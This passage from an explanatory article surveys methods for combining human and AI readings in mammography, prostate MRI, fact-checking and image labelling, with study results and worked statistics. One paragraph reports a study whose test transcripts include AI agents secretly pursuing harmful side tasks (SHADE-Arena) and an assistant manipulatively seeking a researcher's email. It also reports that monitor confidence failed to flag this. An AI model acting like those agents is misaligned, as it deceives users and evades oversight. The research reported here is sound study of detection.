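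The same rule applies to pairs of people. Phillips and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kurvers and colleagues, in which 140 doctors judged mammograms or skin lesions and made more than 20,000 diagnoses. Pooling doctors' independent judgements beat the best doctor in the group only when the doctors were similarly accurate.

### Ten radiologists and breast ultrasound

In 2021, Shen and colleagues tested averaging with an AI system they trained on breast ultrasound images from New York. Ten radiologists gave BI-RADS grades to 1,024 breasts, 73 of which had cancer. The researchers standardized the grades and the AI's scores, averaged them with equal weights, and set a threshold for each radiologist-AI pair so that its sensitivity matched the radiologist's alone.

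| | Radiologists alone | Average with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 80.7% | 88.0% |
| False alarms (of 951 healthy breasts) | 183 | about 115 |
| Share of breasts sent for biopsy | 24.3% | 17.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 27.1% | 38.0% |

All ten radiologists improved. The researchers acknowledged that equal weights were not optimal, but kept them because weights tuned on the test cases would not carry over to a real clinic. However, they did set the thresholds on the test cases, whereas a clinic would have to choose its threshold beforehand, without knowing exactly what sensitivity it would produce.

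Compared with the AI alone, the average showed no gain in mean area under the ROC curve (0.961 against 0.962). In the equal-spread model, averaging a radiologist at 0.924 with an AI at 0.962 brings no gain if the correlation is about 0.63, so the two may have made many of the same mistakes. The average had higher specificity, at 88.0% against 85.6% for the AI. But the researchers matched each pairing to its own radiologist's sensitivity and the AI to the mean sensitivity of all ten, so the 2.4-point difference isn't a direct comparison. The study shows that averaging with this AI helped radiologists, but it gives only weak evidence that averaging improves on the AI alone.

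Prostate scans are a better example of a gain over both readers. The meta-analysis *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* reports that Cai and colleagues combined AI outputs with radiologists' interpretations. The AI and the radiologists each had an area under the curve of 0.89, and the combination reached 0.94. On images from outside the original data, the separate areas were 0.86 and 0.84, and the combined area was 0.89. Simple averaging would produce these two gains if the correlations between the AI's and radiologists' scores were about 0.24 and 0.43, respectively. Both values are within the range that Mastrianni and colleagues found for mammograms.

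Some researchers vary the weights with the doctor's experience. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, looked for fetuses missing the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. They weighted the AI's probability at 0.7 and a junior doctor's stated confidence at 0.3, and used equal weights for senior doctors. This follows the logic of the ratio condition, but the data are too few to test the weights, because only 3 of the 93 cases from the outside hospital were abnormal. The AI's reported accuracy there was 97.4%, while calling every fetus normal would have been 96.8% accurate.

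### When the human says only yes or no

Many clinics record just the radiologist's decision. They can still compute an average by counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. If the human has weight w and the threshold is t, the case is positive when

w × human answer + (1 − w) × AI score ≥ t

Averaging a yes-or-no human reading with an AI score is equivalent to setting a separate AI threshold for each human answer. Suppose "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the human reading has weight w, and the weighted average must reach t for a positive result. The AI score must then be at least (t − w) ÷ (1 − w) after a "yes" and at least t ÷ (1 − w) after a "no".

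| Human weight | Threshold | AI score needed after "yes" | AI score needed after "no" | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Any | 0.80 | OR, with the AI's threshold at 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.20 | Impossible | AND, with the AI's threshold at 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.71 | Two thresholds |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Any | Impossible | Human alone |

The third row is the two-threshold rule from the end of the last section, in which the human decides every case with an AI score between 0.29 and 0.71. This rule requires a human weight below 0.5. Equal weights favor the human, whose 1 or 0 is the most extreme score possible, so the AI can overrule at most one of the two human answers.

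A more principled method multiplies the AI's odds by the likelihood ratio of the human's answer. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version by Kerrigan and colleagues, who estimate how often the human gives each answer for each true state. For the example human, a "yes" multiplies the odds by 16 and a "no" by 0.21. A clinic that considers a miss as bad as 50 false alarms would recall a woman after a human "yes" if the AI's probability was above about 0.12%, and after a "no" if it was above about 8.7%.

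This calculation assumes that the AI's probabilities are calibrated and that the two readers err independently. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that as the AI approaches the best possible predictor, the independence assumption breaks down and the combined probabilities become less calibrated.

Reducing the human's score to a yes or no also lowers accuracy. In the earlier example of two independent readers with a separation of 1.5, the human could say "yes" to any score above 0.75, halfway between the two means. With the best pair of AI thresholds, the combination then finds 61% of ill people at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 44% for one reader alone and 68% for averaging the full scores.

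Processing yes/no answers cannot recover the reader's confidence. Suppose a radiologist privately assigns a probability of 60% to one group of women and 90% to another, is right about both, and records "yes" for all of them. If the AI gives the two groups the same score, any combination of the answers and scores must also give them the same probability. Nalisnick and colleagues prove more generally that even the best possible combination of an AI's probability with a human's answer alone loses the human's calibration, unless a case's group can be identified from the AI's output.

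## Taking the answer of the more confident reader

If the radiologist states a confidence with each yes or no, the clinic can use it to choose one reader's answer for each case instead of averaging scores. There are two ways to make that choice.

In direct comparison, the clinic takes the answer of whichever reader is more confident. With a cut-off, it uses the AI's answer when the AI's confidence is above a set level and the human's answer otherwise. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that a bone isn't broken and the radiologist is 95% sure that it is. Direct comparison gives a positive result, but a cut-off of 80% gives a negative one, because the AI's confidence is above the cut-off and the rule ignores the radiologist's confidence.

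A cut-off on the AI's confidence leaves out any information that the human's confidence could have added. But the human doesn't have to state any confidence and reads only the cases that the AI is unsure about.

### Pairs of people

Psychologists have tested this rule directly. In 2010, Bahrami and colleagues found that two people who discussed a visual task could do better together than the more accurate of them did alone. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested whether the discussion was necessary. In the first experiment, 38 people worked alone, deciding which of two displays contained an odd item and rating their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat rescaled the ratings so that everyone had the same mean and spread, matched people of similar accuracy into 19 pairs, and took the more confident member's answer on each trial. Koriat called this method maximum-confidence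 slating.

The more confident answer was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair and 67.0% for the other. It beat the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs. Taking the most confident of three people's answers raised accuracy to 71.9%.

The result reversed on questions that most people get wrong. Koriat collected pairs of lines and shapes that mislead the eye, and asked people which line was longer or which shape was larger. On these pairs, the more confident answer was right only 19.9% of the time, worse than either person alone (26.6% and 25.2%). The less confident answer was right 31.9% of the time. In Koriat's example, when two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

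Koriat's explanation is that people feel confident when the clues that come to mind all point the same way, and that most people draw on the same pool of clues. *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* sets out the arithmetic. Suppose each person thinks of five clues and goes with the majority. If 60% of the clues in the pool point to the right answer, a person whose five clues all agree is right 88% of the time, and a person whose clues split three to two is right 60% of the time. If only 40% of the clues point to the right answer, those figures fall to 12% and 40%. Choosing by confidence therefore strengthens whatever belief most people share, true or false. Koriat (2015) calls this amplification in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*.

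A person and an AI system may well use different clues, which would make this less of a problem. Independence also helps the rule in another way. When the same person did the line and shape tasks twice, a week apart, the more confident answer beat the less confident one by only 2.7 percentage points on the ordinary pairs, compared with 6.6 points when two different people answered. Koriat puts this down to the correlation between the two sets of answers, which was 0.63 for one person answering twice and 0.02 for two people.

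### Why direct comparison equals averaging

For a yes/no question, let h and a be the probabilities that the human and the AI give to "yes", so their confidences in "no" are 1 − h and 1 − a. Comparing the two readers' confidences directly and taking the more confident reader's answer gives the same decisions as averaging h and a with equal weights and applying a threshold of 0.5.

- If h and a are on the same side of 0.5, so is their average, and both rules give the shared answer.
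- If h is above 0.5 and a is below it, direct comparison gives "yes" when h > 1 − a, which is the same condition as (h + a) ÷ 2 > 0.5.

Swapping the readers covers the remaining case. In the first section's example, where the human gave a probability of 0.70 and the AI 0.10, both rules give a negative result. Averaging log-odds also gives the same decisions at this threshold, because its result also depends only on whether h is greater than 1 − a.

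The two rules do attach different confidence to the result. In that example, the average of 0.40 means a 60% chance of "no", whereas direct comparison keeps the AI's 90%. *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, a study of how pairs of people combine their judgements, compared both rules with what the pairs did. Both accounted for the pairs' choices equally well but made very different predictions about their joint confidence.

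The decisions can differ if the clinic changes the average's threshold or weights. With a weight of 0.8 on the human, for example, the average rises to 0.58, which is positive at a threshold of 0.50, but direct comparison still gives a negative result.

They can also differ when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose a patient is short of breath and the readers consider three causes:

| | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Blood clot |
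|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| AI | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.425 | 0.275 |

Direct comparison gives pneumonia, because the human's 0.55 is the highest confidence. It ignores the very low probability that the AI gave pneumonia. Averaging gives heart failure, both readers' second choice.

Direct comparison and averaging are the same rule for yes/no questions, so a much weaker reader can reduce the accuracy of either. *Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) applied Koriat's rule to 29 pairs of men without matching them for skill. The rule beat the better member of a pair only when the weaker member's sensitivity to the visual target was more than about 0.6 times the stronger member's. Averaging has about the same limit in the last section's equal-spread model when the readers' errors have a correlation of 0.25, so the figure is plausible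 for people who share some errors.

Pairs who made a joint decision after seeing each other's confidence did better than the rule when their skills were unequal. They tended to follow the partner whose confidence better predicted whether they were right, which a fixed comparison can't do. Bang and colleagues also tried taking the faster answer, since people tend to answer sooner when they are sure. A clinic that records reading times but not confidence could use this rule, though it beat the better member in only five pairs.

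### When a miss is worse than a false alarm

A threshold of 0.5 gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight. They aren't equally bad in screening, so choosing a reader by directly comparing confidence is a poor rule there, even if both readers state their confidence accurately.

If 1% of people are ill, as before, the human example reader is right in 13.9% of "positive" readings and 99.8% of "negative" ones. For the AI, the figures are 7.5% and 99.8%. Whenever the two disagree, the one who says "negative" is therefore far more confident, and rightly so. Comparing their confidence directly gives a negative result in every such case, which is the same as using the AND rule. By the cost test, AND is the best choice for these readers only if a miss is less than 28 times as bad as a false alarm.

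More detailed probabilities don't solve the problem. Suppose a radiologist puts a woman's chance of cancer at 30% and the AI puts it at 1%. The AI is 99% sure that she is healthy, so taking the more confident reader's answer clears her. But the average is 15.5%, so a clinic with the 2% recall threshold from the earlier examples should recall her unless it has good reason to trust the AI far more than the radiologist.

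One remedy is to measure confidence from the recall threshold instead of from 0.5. The radiologist's odds of cancer are about 21 times the threshold odds, and the AI's are about half the threshold odds. The radiologist is much further from the threshold, so the clinic follows that reading and recalls the woman. But this rule gives the same decision as averaging the two log-odds and using 2% as the threshold, so the clinic might as well average.

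### Calibrated confidence and useful confidence

A reader's confidence can be accurate on average and still be useless for deciding which reader to follow. Suppose two AI systems each judge 100 cases and get 80 right. System A reports 80% confidence in every case. System B reports 99% confidence in 60 cases and gets all of them right. It reports 90% confidence in the other 40 and gets 20 right.

System A is perfectly calibrated, and System B is badly overconfident. Suppose each is paired with a human who is right 70% of the time on every kind of case and reports 70% confidence. The human is never more confident than System A, so the combination always uses System A's answer and gets 80 cases right. The combination with System B does no better at first, because System B's 90% is also higher than the human's 70%. But past cases would show that System B is right only half the time when it reports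 90%. Once the clinic corrects for this, the human's answer is used in those 40 cases and is right in 28 of them, compared with 20 for System B, which brings the total to 88. No correction can do the same for System A, because it reports the same confidence in every case.

System A lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, point out that calibration can often be corrected afterwards, while improving discrimination usually requires changing the AI model itself. They measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With ties counted as half, this chance is 0.5 for System A and 0.875 for System B. The measure is the area under an ROC curve that compares right answers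 with wrong ones, whereas the usual curve compares ill people with healthy ones.

Li and Steyvers derive a formula for the accuracy of the combination. In its simplest version, the human is right with the same probability h in every case. Direct comparison then becomes a cut-off, placed at the AI confidence where the AI's accuracy drops to h. If the AI's overall accuracy is a, and the mean confidence of its right and wrong answers (in log-odds) differs by d standard deviations, then

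combined accuracy = h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = (log-odds of h − log-odds of a) ÷ d − d ÷ 2

The first term covers the cases that go to the human, and the second covers those that the AI keeps and gets right. If the human is right 75% of the time, an AI with 80% accuracy and a discrimination of 0.64 (d = 0.5) gives a combined accuracy of 81.5%. An AI with only 75% accuracy but a discrimination of 0.86 (d = 1.5) gives 85.3%. The less accurate AI gives the better combined result because its confidence is a better guide to when the human should take over.

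Li and Steyvers tested a fuller version of the formula, in which the human's confidence also varies, on distorted photographs of objects. People had labelled the photographs with low, medium or high confidence. 20 versions of five neural networks from the 2010s had also labelled them, each with its own confidence scores. Li and Steyvers replaced each stated confidence with the reader's observed accuracy at that level and took the answer with the higher figure. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the results. At a given accuracy, both people and networks were more useful in combination when their confidence better distinguished their correct answers from their errors. The accuracy at each confidence level was estimated from the same photographs, so the combined results are somewhat optimistic.

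### Putting both readers on one scale

A radiologist's "fairly sure" and an AI's 0.93 can't be compared directly. The most reliable way to compare them is to convert both to observed accuracy, using past cases with known answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) did this with isotonic regression, which estimates the share of correct answers at each confidence level, assuming that this share never falls as confidence rises. On new items, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 18.2 to 7.7 percentage points for the AI and from 15.8 to 3.8 for the humans.

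Without known answers, a clinic can still rescale both readers' confidence to the same mean and spread, as Koriat did. This corrects for a reader who uses only the top of the scale, but it also removes real differences in accuracy, so a reader who is right 95% of the time ends up with the same average confidence as one who is right 60% of the time. In the experiment by Bang and colleagues, this kind of rescaling helped pairs of similar skill and hurt pairs of unequal skill, though both effects were small.

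People who work together may develop a common confidence scale by themselves. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes a study by Fusaroli and colleagues in which pairs came to use similar words for their confidence, and pairs whose words matched more closely gained more accuracy. Under a fixed rule, the readers don't communicate, so someone else has to convert their confidence to a common scale. Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee a gain, because no fixed rule is safe for every pair of readers (the next section gives the theorem).

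### Checking facts with a cut-off

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, reports the clearest success for a cut-off. The study used 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written in answer to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated the majority of three labels as the truth.

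For the AI reader, the team had trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, to search the web and weigh the evidence. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict, so it could range from 0.5 to 1. The human readers were 475 online workers with no special skill in fact-checking, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average.

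| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 sentences with AI confidence of 0.62 or less |
|---|---|---|
| One human, on average | 75.1% | – |
| Majority of humans | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI above 0.62, human majority otherwise | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The humans' accuracy was only 9 points lower on the 280 sentences than on the rest, while the AI's was 27 points lower. Using the humans' answers for these sentences gave about 30 more correct answers, which accounts for the whole rise from 87.7% to 89.3%. A gain this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.012).

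Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably inflates the gain a little. However, the combination beat the AI at a range of cut-offs below 0.74, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular value. A later round provides a partial check. It used the same sentences and cut-off but new ratings from more practised workers, and the combination reached 90.3%.

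The human side of this combination is a panel, which costs more than a single reader. In a separate round, individual workers without help were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences. At that level, the combination would reach about 88.7%, and the gain over the AI would be 1 point instead of 1.6. (Showing workers the evidence that the AI had found raised the panel's combined result to 91.3%.)

Jain and colleagues also asked the workers how confident they were but didn't use those responses. The study therefore can't show whether comparing confidence directly would have done better than the cut-off.

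### A broader set of tasks

Xu and colleagues tested both methods on a much wider range of questions, including science problems, logic puzzles, long reading passages, fact look-ups and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI reader was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The human readers were 420 online workers, at least three per question, who answered between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers used 40% of the questions to calibrate confidence and choose cut-offs, and tested the calibrated methods on the other 952.

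The AI was right on 68.9% of the 952 test questions and the human majority on 49.9%. The two best combinations reached 69.3%, a gain of 4 questions over the AI alone. The first used the human's answer only if the human's confidence was above one cut-off and the AI's was below another. The second used the human's answer if the AI's confidence was below a cut-off and also lower than the human's. The four questions gained by the first combination were three fact look-ups and one science question.

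The study was too small to tell whether such a gain is real. Xu and colleagues had planned for about 1,500 test questions, based on the gain that Jain and colleagues found. They estimate that, with the 952 they used, a real gain of 0.4 points would have reached statistical significance only 5.4% of the time, barely more often than if there were no gain.

But the counts of right and wrong answers show why there was so little to gain:

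| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human majority right** | 390 | 85 |
| **Human majority wrong** | 266 | 211 |

Switching to the humans' answer could help only on the 85 questions in the top right cell (8.9% of the total), which the humans got right and the AI got wrong. Always choosing the right reader would have given 77.8% accuracy. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to these questions. After calibration, it averaged 0.65 on them, compared with 0.77 on questions that only the AI got right. It was lowest, at 0.52, on questions that both got wrong, where switching would not have helped. The researchers' method sent only 9 of the 85 questions to the humans. Even the best possible cut-off, chosen using the test answers, would have reached only 69.5%.

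Confidence was least useful for detecting deception. Across the three sets of transcripts, it separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance (about 0.5), and no calibration method changed that. In one set, SHADE-Arena, an AI agent may be secretly carrying out a harmful task alongside its assigned one. Perfect selection would have raised accuracy on those transcripts from 57.8% to 79.7%, but choosing by confidence gained nothing, and GPT-5-mini was often confident when it was wrong.

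Xu and colleagues suggest the type of case could be a better guide than confidence. In another set of transcripts, the cases that only the humans got right involved social manipulation, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address. The cases that only the AI got right involved technical threats such as suspicious links. The team noticed this pattern after seeing the answers, so it needs testing on new transcripts.

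On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, the AI alone got 46 right. Taking the human's answer whenever the AI's confidence fell below a cut-off got 49 right, and taking it only if the human was also more confident than the AI got 51. Comparing the two readers' confidence may have improved slightly on the cut-off alone, but these differences are too small to rule out chance.

Both studies used lay workers and AI models that newer models now outperform. Experts might be right on more of the questions the AI gets wrong, and a stronger AI would get fewer questions wrong. The gain for a different pair of readers may therefore be larger or smaller than in either study.

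### Mammograms that the AI is sure about

Verboom and colleagues tried a cut-off in Dutch breast screening. They used 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The AI model came from ScreenPoint Medical, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. It gave each examination a score for the probability of cancer and a separate measure of that score's uncertainty.

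When the AI was certain, the rule used only its score to decide whether to recall the woman. When the AI was uncertain, the rule used the decision of the two radiologists who had read the examination at the time. The researchers split the women into two equal groups, chose the thresholds on one and tested the rule on the other, which avoids the main weakness of the fact-checking study.

| | Two radiologists | AI when certain, radiologists otherwise |
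|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 examinations | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Recalls per 1,000 examinations | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Share of examinations radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |

The AI's certainty separated easier cases from harder ones. The AI had an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was uncertain. The certain group had 9.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 8.6 in the uncertain group, so it wasn't simply a group of healthy women. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to fall in the uncertain group.

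The researchers compared eight measures of uncertainty, according to HealthDay's *AI Mammography Interpretation Model With Uncertainty Quantifications Can Reduce Radiologist Workload* (2025). The one they chose was the entropy of the mean probability of cancer in the most suspicious region of the image. For a probability p, entropy is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. A limit on entropy therefore lets the AI decide cases at both ends of the scale and leaves those in the middle to the radiologists, much like the two-threshold rule described earlier.

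In two of the published examples, the AI gave women with cancer scores of 40 and 44, which were too low for a recall. The AI's certainty was low in both cases, so the rule would have used the radiologists' readings, and the radiologists had recalled both women. The rule would have missed only one cancer found at screening, a ductal carcinoma in situ (an early cancer confined to the milk ducts) in a 52-year-old woman. The AI gave her a cancer score of 30, with enough certainty for the rule to clear her. The radiologists had disagreed about her and recalled her only after arbitration.

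Equal detection rates in past data are weaker evidence than they look. The test group had only about 180 cancers, including those found between screening rounds, so a modest drop in detection could easily go unnoticed. About 19% of recalls would have come from the AI alone, and for women the radiologists had cleared, the records can't show what an immediate work-up would have found. Verboom told AJMC (2025), a managed-care journal, that the numbers probably won't apply directly to countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

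## Fitting the rule to past cases, and why that is needed

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study rules that turn two calibrated probabilities into a yes or no and always give the same answer for the same pair of scores. They prove that any such rule will be less accurate than the worse reader for some pairs of readers, unless it in effect always follows one particular reader. So a clinic that knows both of its readers are well calibrated, but has no record of how their answers go together, can't be sure that combining them will be at least as accurate as the worse reader alone.

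These 35 cases show how that can happen:

| Human score | AI score | Cases | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 27 | Positive |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 3 | Negative |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 3 | Negative |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | Positive |

The human gives a score of 0.9 in 30 cases, of which 27 are positive, and a score of 0.4 in 5 cases, of which 2 are positive, so the human is perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.5, the human is right in 30 of the 35 cases. The AI has the same figures.

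Averaging gives the six discordant cases a score of 0.65, which makes them positive. OR and taking the more confident answer also make them positive. All six are actually negative, so these three rules get 27 cases right, while AND gets 33.

AND isn't safe either. Swap positive and negative throughout, so that every score of 0.9 becomes 0.1 and every 0.4 becomes 0.6, and its advantage turns into a loss:

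| Rule | Right in the original 35 | Right after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Either reader alone | 30 | 30 |
| Averaging, or the more confident answer | 27 | 27 |
| OR | 27 | 33 |
| AND | 33 | 27 |

### How the proof works

Peng and colleagues give a recipe for building a failure for any rule. Take a rule that says "positive" when the human's score is 0.9 and the AI's is 0.4, against the AI's own answer. For that rule, the recipe produces these cases:

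| Human score | AI score | Cases | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 3 | Negative |
| 0.9 | 1 | 27 | Positive |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2 | Positive |

Both readers are calibrated. The rule is wrong on the 3 negative cases, so it gets at most 29 of the 32 right. The human is wrong on the same 3 cases and gets 29 right. The AI is wrong only on the 2 positive cases that it scores at 0.4, so it gets 30 right. The rule is therefore worse than the AI and no better than the human.

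The rule may also go against the human somewhere, for example by saying "positive" when the readings are 0.4 and 0.9. If it does, the same method with the readers swapped gives 32 cases on which the rule is worse than the human and no better than the AI. Across both sets, each reader gets 59 of 64 cases right, and the rule gets at most 58.

Changing the rule's answer to "negative" doesn't help, because the recipe then makes the cases with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 positive and adjusts the numbers of the others to keep both readers calibrated. A rule can avoid this problem only by never going against one of the readers.

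The one exception is when a calibrated reader gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. That answer is always right, so a rule can let the AI overrule the human in those cases and otherwise follow the human. A probability close to 0 or 1 is not enough. Suppose the AI gives 1,000 people a 1% chance of illness, and 10 of them are ill. The human may have flagged exactly those 10, and letting the AI overrule would then miss all of them. Peng and colleagues suggest a design based on the exception, in which one reader decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes.

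### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about accuracy, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If one is worse than the other, the same recipe works as long as each reader's threshold reflects how bad each error is. A clinic that wants a probability rather than a yes or no is in a better position, because the average of the two scores never has a higher mean squared error than the worse reader. In the original 35 cases, this error is 0.101 for the average and 0.111 for each reader, even though the average leads to more wrong calls. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two possible answers.

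The theorem also assumes that nobody knows how the two readers' errors are related. Peng and colleagues note that successful methods of combining predictions add this knowledge in one of two ways. Some assume that errors are independent, as in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, where a majority vote is more likely to be right than a single juror if each juror is right more often than not. Others learn from past cases how the predictions and the truth are related. Nobody can guarantee that a radiologist and an AI system reading the same image make independent errors, so a clinic needs past cases.

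In the 35-case example, the clinic would only need simple counting to choose a rule. It would find from its records that all six discordant cases were negative, and would choose AND. The cost test for choosing between OR and AND uses the same kind of count.

### Moving the AI's threshold after the human's call

The formula that multiplies the AI's odds by the likelihood ratio of the human's call comes from *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021). The formula uses the human's error rates on past cases.

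Suppose the human has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. A positive call's likelihood ratio is then 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, and a negative call's is 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.22. If the clinic calls a case positive when the combined probability is above 0.5, a positive call from the human lowers the AI score needed from 0.5 to 0.11, and a negative call raises it to 0.82. The human therefore decides every case with an AI score between these two thresholds, which depend on the human's track record.

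The formula also works with many possible answers. The human's record is then a confusion matrix, a table showing, for each true answer, how often the human gives each possible answer. In one example, a person labelled a distorted photograph of a bear as a dog, while the AI gave "bear" a probability of 0.78. The combined answer was "bear", with a probability of 0.74.

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of photographs labelled by online workers, using one worker's label for each image. One set has 10 possible labels and the other, with distorted images, has 16.

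| | Human error | AI error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 labels | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| 16 labels, distorted images | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

The AI made more mistakes than the people in both rows, yet adding it removed at least a third of the human error.

The gain depends on the AI's confidence as well as its accuracy. Kerrigan and colleagues showed this by making one AI's probabilities more or less extreme without changing any of its answers. When the AI was very overconfident, its score nearly always outweighed the human's label, and the combined error approached the AI's own. When it was very underconfident, the combined error approached the human's. Calibrated probabilities gave a lower error than either extreme.

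The method therefore has to calibrate the AI first, using a single number that stretches or shrinks all the AI's probabilities. For one network, ten labelled images cut the average calibration error from 5.2 to 3.0 percentage points, and 5,000 images did no better. Ten images were also enough for the combination to beat both the human and the AI. Because ten images are too few to estimate a ten-by-ten confusion matrix, the method starts by assuming that the human is about as accurate as the AI was on its training images, then adjusts this using the labelled images. The assumption was a good one in these tests, but a clinic whose radiologist and AI differ widely in accuracy would need more data to correct it.

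Kerrigan and colleagues also have a version that estimates the truth and the error rates together from the human's labels and the AI's probabilities, without needing the true answers. This would be attractive in medicine, where outcomes are slow to arrive, but it treats agreement between the readers as evidence that they are right. If both tend to miss the same faint tumours, it will count those misses as correct answers.

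The formula's main weakness is that it assumes the two readers make errors independently. If they don't, it can fail even when the clinic knows each reader's error rates exactly. In the original 35-case example, the human calls 27 of the 29 positive cases and 3 of the 6 negative cases positive, so a positive call has a likelihood ratio of 1.86. Combining that call with an AI score of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.55, so the formula classifies those cases as positive, although all of them are negative. It gets 27 of the 35 cases right, the same as averaging.

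### When both readers use the same evidence

Nalisnick and colleagues explain in their 2026 calibration analysis how this assumption leads to double counting. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.8 and has already taken in everything visible in the image. If the human looks at the same image and says "yes", with a likelihood ratio of 8, the formula raises the probability to 0.97. The true chance is still 0.8, because the human has added no information. If the human says "no", the formula lowers the probability to 0.47 and reverses the AI's call, even though the human has again added no information.

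A better AI makes this worse, because it leaves less for the human to add. Nalisnick and colleagues varied the AI's calibration on the distorted photographs, where people and networks are given the same images. The best-calibrated version of the AI never gave the best combined predictions.

The next experiment used photographs of skin lesions and replaced the human with simple computer models that had access to different information. The combination was most accurate with the best-calibrated AI when the simulated human knew only the patient's age and sex and where the lesion was, but with the worst-calibrated AI when the simulated human used the same images as the AI. Real dermatologists see both the lesion and the patient, so they fall in between. Still, the experiment suggests that this formula works better with a doctor who has talked to the patient than with one who reads only the image.

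Fitting the two readers jointly can avoid double counting. If the human's "yes" made no difference in past cases once the AI's score was known, a jointly fitted rule will give it no weight. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the best possible rule of this kind can stay perfectly calibrated when the AI is, but the formula that assumes independence can't.

Private information is also a reason to combine the readings rather than choose between the readers. A system that uses only the image to decide who should handle a case can't detect when the doctor has learned something decisive from the patient. A combined score reflects that knowledge through the doctor's answer.

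### Estimating how much the errors overlap

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) estimates the overlap instead of assuming there is none. In its model, each reader has a hidden score for every possible label, and the score for the true label is higher on average. The model estimates how accurate each reader is, how strongly the readers' scores rise and fall together, and how people turn their hidden scores into ratings of low, medium or high confidence.

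The data came from five neural networks and 145 people, who labelled 1,200 photographs at four levels of distortion. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person and a network therefore made less similar mistakes than two people or two networks did.

If the clinic uses the best weights, the combined separation in this model (here between right and wrong labels) is

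√[(s₁² + s₂² − 2r × s₁ × s₂) ÷ (1 − r²)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the readers' own separations and r is their correlation. Two readers with separations of 1.5 reach 1.84 at a correlation of 0.33, which is one of the values that Steyvers and colleagues use for a person and a network. At 0.62, their value for two people, they reach only 1.67. A person therefore gains more from an equally good AI than from an equally good colleague. By the same formula, the AI could have as little as 79% of the person's separation and still add as much as the colleague would.

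Steyvers and colleagues call a person and an AI complementary if the pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of AIs. This standard differs from beating each reader alone, and in their data a pair met it only when the person and the AI were about equally accurate.

The formula can also make the best weight for the weaker reader negative. This happens when the ratio of the weaker reader's separation to the stronger reader's is smaller than the correlation. The weaker score then mainly helps to estimate the noise that both scores share, which the rule can subtract. An ordinary average never uses negative weights, and a clinic would need a lot of data before trusting one.

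Steyvers and colleagues also measured how much each kind of information improved the combined answer. An error model here is a correction for each reader's habitual mistakes, such as confusing cats with dogs.

| Information used besides the two labels | Accuracy, least distortion | Accuracy, most distortion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Error model | 90.1% | 67.4% |
| Human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
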